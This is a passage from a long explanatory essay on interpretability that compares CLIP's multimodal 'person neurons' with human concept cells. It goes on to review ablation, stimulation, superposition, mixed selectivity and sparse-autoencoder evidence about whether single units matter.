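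Whether a typographic error is a mistake by the unit depends on what its activation stands for. Responding to the "iPod" note on the apple is a mistake if the activation stands for an iPod in the picture, but correct if it stands for anything to do with iPods. The broader description fits the training better, since responding to the note could help match the picture with a caption that mentions it. But it describes a topic more than a concept of an object, because a person who has the concept of an iPod can tell an iPod from a piece of paper with its name on it.

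Human concept cells can also respond to written words, as the Halle Berry cell did to the actress's name. The patient could presumably still tell the name from the actress, and other cells could have registered that difference. CLIP has units for features of text too, such as the ending "-ing", but written words can still make it misclassify images. These errors are therefore stronger evidence of a difference between CLIP as a whole and a person than of one between a single unit and a single cell.

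Goh and colleagues make their own comparison with people, based on the Stroop effect. People are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP made many errors when classifying such words by colour. It cannot take longer over a harder picture, as people do, so the similarity is limited to the interference from the word's meaning.

### Grandmother neurons, concept neurons and topic features

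According to the article's record of contributions, Goh first discovered the multimodal units, and Cammarata then drew the connection with cells in the brain, which "became the overall framing of the article". The comparison therefore can't explain why the team noticed the first units, but it could still have influenced which ones they presented. With thousands of units available, they could look for matches to the few famous human cells, and they paired the Trump unit with a cell for Bill Clinton and a *Star Wars* unit with a *Star Wars* cell.

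Goh and colleagues rejected the name "grandmother neuron" because the units also respond to associated things, which does not fit how many neuroscientists understand the term. They avoided "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. They prefer to think of them as a visual version of topic features, which in language models respond to words with related meanings. This fits the unit for Hitler, which also responds weakly to German food, and the unit for immigration, which also responds to Latin America. A network could learn both associations from captions.

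Other accounts described the units more boldly. OpenAI's announcement called them a clue that abstraction may be a "common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* introduced the finding with the idea of the grandmother cell. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists the units under "concept neurons", the term their discoverers had avoided.

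Some neuroscientists also use the stronger term. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) refer to "concept cells" in CLIP. Their co-author Leila Reddy had helped write the 2005 report on human cells. The team found that networks trained on both pictures and language explain fMRI activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained on only one. This is evidence that whole patterns of activity are similar, not that any one unit resembles a concept cell.

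In the course notes written with Bau, Sheridan Feucht calls the analogy with Halle Berry cells "a little bit weird". CLIP has to connect pictures with high-level descriptions to succeed at its training task, and Feucht adds that the human findings are themselves contentious. The training task explains why CLIP connects a face with a name, but not why a single unit should do so, since CLIP could have used a combination of units, as it apparently does for most people. Feucht agrees that finding the connection in one unit is surprising.

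### CLIP units and human concept cells compared

The table compares the two kinds of evidence. "Measured" means researchers applied a stated test or counted responses, and "examples" means they selected cases to illustrate a property.

| | Person neurons in CLIP | Human concept cells | Basis of the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers found them | Inspected the units of a whole layer | Recorded wherever patients' electrodes happened to be | None; the methods differ |
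| Stimuli | A large image collection; about 650 images labelled for the Trump unit | About 90 pictures per session in 2005 | None; the samples differ greatly |
| Response to names | Images of printed words | Written names and, for some cells, spoken names | Measured in cells; mostly examples in CLIP |
| Response to associates | Weaker for Pence and Bannon in the Trump unit | Some cells respond to related people | Measured for the Trump unit; mostly examples in cells |
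| Invariance | Photographs, drawings, costumes and effigies | Different views of one subject | Measured in cells; examples and one labelled set in CLIP |
| Place in the system | Last convolutional layer, just before comparison with captions | Memory region beyond the visual pathway | None; the places differ |
| Origin | Training on 400 million captioned pictures | The patient's own experience | General: both depend on what the system has encountered |

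No row has the same measurement on both sides. The 2005 team tested invariance statistically, while the evidence for most CLIP units consists of the images and words that activate them most. Researchers could run the same kind of test on the CLIP units, using about seven pictures of each person, that person's written name and other people's names. The results would show how many units respond to only one person's name.

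The responses to a person's associates are harder to compare with those of human cells, because the criteria used in 2005 would have missed a cell's weak responses to an actress's colleagues. The Trump unit's negative values are also hard to compare, because a human cell that is almost silent at rest would barely show inhibition.

### Similar units in newer models

CLIP keeps pictures and typed text in separate networks until the final comparison. Newer models such as LLaVA feed both into one language model as a single sequence of tokens. Researchers can then check whether the same unit responds to a picture and to typed words, which is a stronger test for a concept neuron than whether it responds to a photograph of a word.

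*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes units that respond mainly to image tokens, others that respond mainly to text tokens, and multimodal units that respond to both. The images and text that activated a multimodal unit usually had related content. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) found that such units in LLaVA are most active at the parts of an image that show what the corresponding noun names.

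*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) studied features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. For most of the ImageNet categories it examined in LLaVA, the features most active for pictures overlapped with those most active for text. The paper presents this result as preliminary. Nouns and ImageNet categories are much broader than one person, so these overlaps are not evidence of new person neurons.

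The closest parallel for individual names comes from text-only language models, in which *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", units that respond to one person or other named thing. The researchers compared prompts about the same entity, ranked units by how consistently they responded, and took the top unit as the candidate entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, these units also responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. CLIP's image units, by contrast, showed no sign of connecting words in non-Latin scripts with their meanings.

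The search produced candidates in all seven models tested, but this alone is weak evidence because every ranking has a top unit, even if that unit is not special. Intervening on the candidates is more informative, and it had clear and consistent effects only in Qwen2.5-7B.

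## Whether the network or the brain uses the selective unit

CLIP's Trump unit responds strongly to photographs of Donald Trump, but this does not show that CLIP uses the unit to recognise him. The unit might have little influence on the output, or other units might serve the same function. In *Grandmother cells*, Thomas and French illustrate the problem with an imaginary machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. One of its outputs only controls a light, which has a different colour for each dish. The light shows what the machine will serve, but the machine would serve the same food without it.

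*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a similar gap in people. Researchers could tell the category of a picture from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of them predicted how people categorised it.

### What ablation and stimulation can show

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, meaning that the system performs worse without it. Stimulation tests whether a unit is sufficient, meaning that its activity can produce an effect without the usual cause. Experimenters stimulate brain cells with a small electric current, and network units by setting their activation to a high value.

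Both tests can miss a unit that the system uses if other units do the same job. Suppose a network has three bed units and answers "bedroom" if at least two of them are active. A photograph of a bed activates all three, so switching one off leaves two active and the answer stays the same. In a photograph without a bed, switching one on leaves only one active, so the answer also stays the same. An experimenter who changes one unit at a time would conclude that each is neither necessary nor sufficient, although the three together are necessary and sufficient.

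Brains have backups of this kind too. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. The activity of cells in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended.

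Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds recover their song after permanently losing the region. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region disturbs other regions that receive its signals. In a network, the result can depend on what replaces the missing activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero.

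### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten image categories of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured how much each removal increased the network's error on new images, and compared this with the unit's class selectivity using a rank correlation, which is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage and 0 if there is no such tendency.

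The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or computing their preferred images, may be misleading.

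Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, possibly because early units detect simple features that many classes share. A unit for vertical edges would have low class selectivity, because most kinds of picture contain vertical edges, but removing it could affect every later layer. The later layers, where researchers usually look for object detectors, showed no correlation.

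How much a network depends on single units also varies with what it has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood this removal better than the five that did worst.

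### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes can hide what a selective unit does. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 100 equally large classes and classifies 80 per cent of the pictures in each class correctly. The table shows the effect of removing a specialised unit, which matters to one class, or a general unit, which matters slightly to all of them.

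| Unit removed | Accuracy for class A | Accuracy for each of the other 99 classes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specialised unit | 30% | 80% | 79.5% |
| General unit | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Without the specialised unit, the network fails on most pictures of class A, but this 50-point drop in one of 100 classes lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Removing the general unit lowers overall accuracy twice as much, although no single class's accuracy falls noticeably. If ten other classes each gained five points when the specialised unit was removed, overall accuracy would not change. Overall accuracy therefore makes specialised units look unimportant even if the network depends on them for one class.

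Zhou and colleagues found such units in AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfall scenes by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

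The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs per class. But a fall of 50 points corresponds to about 100 of the 200 waterfall photographs, far too many to be luck. Chance also would not explain why removing a bed unit most reduces accuracy on scenes with beds.

Removing more selective units did more damage to the class they affected most, so class selectivity does predict this kind of importance. It is less good at predicting which class will be damaged most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each class, and tested it on new copies of the network. It was right for only 38 per cent of units, though guessing would be right for just 0.3 per cent.

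Training can also make a network depend less on any single unit. In one version of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step. This network was 2 per cent less accurate, but removing any one unit from that layer reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. Redundancy may not explain every case in which removing a unit has little effect. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that interpretable units tend to be independent of the other units in their layer, yet are not critical to performance on new data.

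### Removing and switching on object units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a version of VGG-16 that recognises the same 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone harmed recognition. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy on new photographs. In the ski-resort test, the network only had to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

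| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, at least within this layer. The same pattern appeared for the other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

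The researchers chose these units for their importance, so the experiment does not show that a typical selective unit is important. The network seems to recognise a ski resort by combining units for several things found there, rather than by using a ski-resort detector. Units that mattered to many scenes matched labelled concepts better than units that mattered to only one. The test shows that the network uses a snow unit to recognise ski resorts, but not that it uses the unit to recognise snow.

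Bau and colleagues also changed units in an image generator trained on photographs of churches. A generator's units become active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" helps to draw trees rather than responding to them. Removing the 20 units most closely associated with trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

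Bau and colleagues switched units on to test whether they were sufficient to produce an object. When they set 20 door units to a high activation at a place on a building, the generator often drew a door there, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree, so the door units are sufficient only where a door fits the rest of the picture.

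### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. Their networks learned by minimising

classification error − α × mean class selectivity

Training discourages selective units when α is negative, because they increase the quantity that training minimises, and encourages them when α is positive. The researchers did not apply this to the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes, and they trained 20 networks for each setting.

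In a network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Accuracy fell when selectivity was lowered beyond that. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Positive values of α, which encourage selectivity, reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and with α at 5, accuracy in the first network fell to about 25 per cent.

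These are strong results because the researchers changed selectivity directly. A network can clearly classify pictures well with units that are much less selective than those it would normally learn. But a network trained this way has learned a different solution, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary network does not use its selective units. AlexNet could have learned to recognise youth hostels without a bed unit and still depend on the one it learned. The harm from extra selectivity is also hard to interpret, because the training pushed whole layers to be selective for classes, when some of their units may have been more useful as detectors of features that classes share.

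The role of selective units may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage early on than later. They might therefore help a network learn even if the finished network depends on them less.

### Interventions in newer models

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) gives a clear example of units that respond to something but do not help the model deal with it. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes it harder for a model to reconstruct hidden parts of a scene. Singh and Krishna found 36 units that consistently responded to speckle more than to other patterns. They then gave the model a noisy scene but set chosen units to their activations for the clean version.

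Correcting the 36 speckle units made the reconstruction slightly worse. Correcting 64 other units in an early layer recovered 44.1 per cent of the accuracy lost to speckle. When the researchers corrected the 64 units but held the speckle units at their noisy values, 96.5 per cent of the improvement remained.

Singh and Krishna had chosen the 64 units for their estimated effect on the reconstruction, so we would expect these units to do better. But the improvement held for new scenes, and activations from a different clean scene made the reconstruction worse, so the units must carry information about the particular scene. Because speckle is not an object, the result provides little evidence about whether a model uses its dog units to recognise dogs.

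Other studies changed groups of units:

- *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with clusters of face-selective units. Driving 15 per cent of them made the model report a face for nearly every picture, and suppressing the top 10 per cent impaired its recognition of faces.
- In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), researchers had to switch off 8 to 26 per cent of the units in one model's vision network before its perception failed. In the component that passes visual information to the language model, 0.33 to 1.63 per cent was enough.
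- *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) compared the units most critical to each of four tasks that combine pictures and language, and found that most were critical to only one.

The most specific effect comes from a model that solves number puzzles, not a vision model. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used boards on which two squares could each be filled with certainty. Removing the unit or units associated with one square lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 but hardly affected the model's score for the other square. This second square served as a control, which rules out general damage to the model. A similar test in a vision model could remove a bed unit and compare the effect on photographs of beds and sofas.

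Some recent papers also use "intervention" or "causal" for changes to the picture. *LINE* (2026) removed a volcano from a photograph, and the activation of a supposed volcano unit fell to near zero. Ji and colleagues call their test with generated pictures an intervention too. Such tests can confirm what makes a unit respond, but not whether the response affects the network's answer.

### Stimulating and silencing the face areas

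In monkeys, many face-selective cells cluster in patches, so an experimenter can stimulate or silence large numbers of them at once. Hu and colleagues cite four studies of this kind as evidence that face-selective cells have a causal role in perceiving faces.

Afraz and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. Stimulating places where the cells preferred faces made the monkeys choose "face" more often. Moeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face patches while monkeys compared pictures. This strongly affected the monkeys' judgements of faces but also of some other objects. Sadagopan and colleagues (2017) silenced a face patch with a drug, and the monkeys became worse at detecting faces. Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus in an epilepsy patient, who reported that the face of the person in front of him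 had changed.

These studies provide much better evidence of use than recordings do, because the experimenters changed the activity and then saw behaviour or perception change. The silencing experiment also shows that the patch contributes to normal face detection. But the evidence is about regions rather than single cells. An electric current spreads from the electrode tip and excites many cells, as well as fibres that only pass through the area.

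Stimulating a cluster therefore cannot show what any single cell does. Stimulating all the cells in a patch could make a monkey more likely to report a face whether each cell stood for one person or helped to represent hundreds of faces. Afraz and colleagues' monkeys only had to decide whether there was a face, so their answers could not show whether a cell stood for one individual. An experimenter who stimulated a single cell might see no effect even if the brain uses it, as with the three bed units.

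### Has anyone lost only their grandmother?

Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they affect behaviour. They describe three ways in which such cells could connect to the cells that produce a response such as "Hi, Grandma". In all three, a distributed population of cells also represents the grandmother. The table adds the expected effect of stimulation in each case.

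| Wiring | Effect of removing the grandmother cells | Effect of stimulating them |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end: no connection to the response cells | None | None |
| Bottleneck: nearly all signals pass through the grandmother cells | Loss of recognition of the grandmother | A false report of the grandmother |
| Integrated: the distributed population also drives the response cells | Little or none | Possibly a false report |

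Thomas and French consider the integrated wiring most likely and conclude that the cells lack causal efficacy. But the table shows that being unnecessary is different from having no effect. Grandmother cells with integrated wiring send signals to the response cells and might be able to trigger them on their own. Only dead-end cells would have no effect, like the light on the food machine.

Some evidence comes from recordings of 219 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell trees from other things. A computer program used the recordings to identify which kind of picture the monkey had seen, and was right 83 per cent of the time. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when 57 cells that responded only to trees or only to other things were left out, but it fell greatly without 49 cells that responded to both but preferred one.

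This shows that the broadly responsive cells carried enough information for the program, but not which cells the monkey used, because the researchers removed data from an analysis without silencing any cells. The selective cells were also poor examples of grandmother cells for trees, since none responded to every tree.

Thomas and French also argue that if the brain depended on grandmother cells, some patients should lose the ability to recognise one familiar person or thing while still recognising everything else. They know of no such case. In a review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of particular categories, most had trouble with living things in general, and some mainly with animals or with fruit and vegetables. None had lost knowledge of just one familiar thing.

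Thomas and French argue that spare cells elsewhere in the brain might not preserve a patient's concept of their grandmother, because cells with similar preferences usually lie close together and the grandmother cells should too. Early Alzheimer's disease, which they say can cause very local damage, should then sometimes destroy them all. But by the same reasoning, the cells for other old women or other relatives should be close by, and damage that destroyed all of the grandmother cells would probably destroy many of those as well. The patient would lose the concepts of a group of people or things, which is closer to what doctors see.

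In the human hippocampus, neighbouring cells respond to unrelated concepts, so the cells for one person may be scattered. The effect of damage would then depend on how many cells respond to each person. Suppose a patient knows 1,000 people and loses a random 30 per cent of the cells. With six cells per person, the chance of losing all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 per cent, so the patient would lose all the cells for about 0.7 people on average. It would be fairly common for such patients to lose the cells for someone they know, but that person would rarely be a close relative, and doctors might not notice.

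If thousands of cells represented each person, as in Lettvin's story, the same damage would spare most of the cells for every person, and the patient would not lose the concept of just one of them. To lose only the concept of a grandmother, a patient would need damage that destroyed nearly all the cells for her and spared nearly all the cells for everyone else, as in the operation Lettvin's fictional surgeon performs. The lack of reported cases is therefore evidence against a few indispensable cells per person, but hardly any evidence against thousands of scattered ones. Recordings from patients also suggest that many cells respond to each person, although each of those cells probably responds to other things as well.

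## Single neurons or combinations of neurons

Removing or switching on single units treats the unit as the natural part of a network to study. Many researchers now interpret combinations of units instead. If the units of a layer have activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, a researcher can give each unit a weight and add up the products:

*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

A set of weights like this is called a direction, because the activations define a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the weights point one way in that space. If two units have activations of 3 and 4, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the direction has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

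A network can use any direction as easily as a single unit, because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to represent features (properties of the input, such as fur or a curve) as directions. Some of the best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language models. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". A direction therefore seems to correspond to gender even if no single number does.

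### Random directions and rotated axes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues asked whether single units are easier to interpret than other directions in the space of activations. They used a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, and picked the new images that most activated each unit, then those that most activated random directions. The digits for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs for AlexNet also seemed to belong together, for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

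They judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest values. Common features are particularly easy to find among digits. All the images for the "loop" direction were 2s, and almost any handful of 2s will have some stroke in common.

Network Dissection reported the opposite result. Random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves did. Bau and colleagues made the mixtures by rotating all the axes together, a rotation that a later layer can undo exactly. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew. In a longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit for each concept with the best rotated combination, and the unit matched better for most concepts.

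Both results can be correct. Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to water, each with activations up to 10, and a direction combines them with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A dog in a lake can score 14 on this direction, so the top images all show wet dogs, and the direction looks as meaningful as a unit. But at a threshold of 5, dry dogs (8) and empty lakes (6) also exceed the threshold, so the direction is a poor detector of either fur or water. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while Network Dissection also counts weaker responses above its threshold.

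Network Dissection compared single units with random directions, which are a weak baseline. It did not show that units are the best directions, and a carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better than any single unit does.

The rectifier probably explains why units differ from random directions. It acts on each unit separately, so it treats the units' axes differently from any others. If two units have values of 3 and −3, the rectifier changes them to 3 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has values of about 4.2 and 0. The rectifier leaves these unchanged, so turning the axes back gives 3 and −3 again. What the network computes therefore depends on which axes the rectifier acts on.

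*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) provides some evidence for this explanation. Rotation made the axes of an ordinary ResNet-50 harder to interpret, but not those of a version without the activation function. However, the altered network had far fewer units that matched a concept before rotation, so there were fewer matches to lose.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

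Even in a layer with a rectifier, many units are polysemantic, including 18 per cent of the CLIP units that Goh and colleagues sampled. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in the first fully connected layer of a classifier for which the search for the image that most strongly activated it produced a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, regardless of the starting point. Images for other units in the fully connected layers showed a single clear subject, such as an arch.

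One possible explanation is that the network's features are directions that do not line up with its units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit's axis as cutting across several meaningful directions. This can happen even if there are enough units for each feature to have its own. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, at least one unit responds to both.

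According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may also represent more features than it has units, so they cannot all have their own unit. A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features in such directions interfere slightly, because the activity of one looks like weak activity of others.

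### Three features in two units

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a feature by taking the weighted sum along its direction and applying the rectifier. The table shows the results when each active feature has a value of 1.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A as read | B as read | C as read |
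|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, the next layer recovers all three values correctly. The active feature contributes −0.5 to each of the other two sums, and the rectifier sets these negative sums to zero. If two are active, each appears at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as for an image with none of them.

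Unit 1's activation rises for feature A and falls for features B and C, so it carries information about all three. Unit 2's activation rises for B, falls for C and doesn't change for A. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate unit 1 most would call it an A unit. Ablation would seem to confirm the name, because without unit 1 the network can't detect A at all but still detects B and C at three quarters of their strength.

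Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two features are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability *p*³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore

1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

The network could instead represent A and B with one unit each and always output the average value of C, with an average error of *p* − *p*². The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. If each feature appears in half the images, sharing the units gives an error of about 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping C. If each appears in one image in a hundred, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for dropping C.

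### Superposition in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

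In these networks, the compressed layer had no rectifier, so there was no reason for features to line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a network with 40 rectified units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each unit handled only one. As they became rarer, some units became polysemantic, and when each feature was present only once in a thousand inputs, all the units were polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a unit would show only its main feature, which fits the finding that some CLIP units respond to different things at moderate activations.

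The experiments show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. They pointed out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected earlier. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but later units could also seem polysemantic because their features are harder for people to recognise as a single thing.

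Directions may not capture everything a network represents either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that scaling up all the activations in a layer keeps their direction the same but can switch later units on or off, so the network may respond differently to the same direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites evidence that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Edge orientation is a simple example, because it depends on the ratio of two filters' outputs, which no single weighted sum can give.

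### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Physiologists also find cells that respond to several things, especially in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in following rules and making decisions. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for cells there that encode a combination of variables. Their 2013 study led many neuroscientists to see such cells as useful rather than a nuisance.

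The benefit depends on how a cell combines the variables. Suppose a monkey must press a left-hand button for red under rule 1 and for green under rule 2. Let *R* be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let *K* be 1 for rule 1 and 0 for rule 2. The monkey should press when *R* and *K* are equal. No weighted sum of *R* and *K* can be high in both cases where they are equal and low in both cases where they differ, because the sum has the same average over each pair. A cell that responds to *R* + *K* doesn't help, since it only provides another weighted sum.

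A cell that fires only for red under rule 1 responds to the product *RK*, which is a non-linear combination. With this cell, the sum

1 − *R* − *K* + 2*RK*

is 1 when the monkey should press the button and 0 otherwise. *Neural population coding* describes this as an increase in the number of dimensions of the population's activity, which lets later cells extract more kinds of information with simple weighted sums.

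Mixed selectivity and superposition both make the response of a single cell or unit ambiguous, but for almost opposite reasons. Superposition represents many features with fewer units, and works best when those features rarely occur together. Non-linear mixed selectivity represents a few variables in more dimensions, and the example needs it because a colour and a rule are present on every trial. A researcher who finds a cell that responds to two things therefore can't tell from that alone whether it reflects superposition or mixed selectivity.

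*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. Single prefrontal cells mixed colour, motion and the monkey's choice, but the researchers could separate the three signals using the activity of the population. Results like this support the view that the right unit of explanation is the population, rather than the single neuron as in Barlow's neuron doctrine.

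Not every cell appears to combine variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports some prefrontal cells selective only for a number, its order or the monkey's decision, and others that combined them. The review of single-neuron selectivity describes the weights of different variables as varying continuously from cell to cell. If so, very selective cells may be one end of a range rather than a special type.

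Units in artificial networks can also have mixed selectivity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 22 per cent of the units in a trained recurrent network responded to both the rule and the stimulus. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9 per cent of the units in a reservoir network, a type of recurrent network whose random internal connections stay fixed during training. Mixed selectivity can therefore arise without learning, so finding it in the brain is weak evidence that learning or evolution produced it for a particular purpose.

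### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a layer holds features in superposition, a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder with more features than the layer has units to look for their directions. If *a* is the list of the layer's activations, the autoencoder calculates a list of feature activations *z* and then an approximation *â* of the original:

*z* = σ(*W*(*a* − *b*) + *c*)

*â* = *Dz* + *b*

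The function σ is a rectifier or something similar that sets many values to zero, and each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that *â* stays close to *a* while *z* remains sparse. Olshausen and Field had the same aim in 1996, but they worked with pixels instead of a layer's activations.

Colin and colleagues had people click where a feature would be active. The features came from autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions. For most of the six vision transformers they studied, that meant 7,680 features, of which 38 could be active for each patch of an image. They tested the features that mattered most to the classification of 559 photographs and left out any that were active in more than a tenth of patches. Their scores therefore apply to useful and fairly rare features rather than typical ones.

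People located features more accurately in models whose features were active in small parts of the image. The rank correlation was 0.91, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from only six models. A model's accuracy at classifying photographs was not significantly related to how well people understood its features.

Naming a feature after the photographs that activate it most remains risky. In their study of DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues point out that photographs chosen for exceeding a threshold tend to lie just above it. A small change in the threshold can replace many of them and make the feature seem to mean something else.

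### Tests with language models

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a feature predicts its activations in new pictures. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then described the feature from the captions and activations for five strongly activating pictures, and used this description to predict the activations in the squares of ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

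They tested three types of autoencoder, each on three vision models and three collections of photographs. The average scores for these 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table gives the average for each type.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 |
| Standard | 50% | 0.26 |

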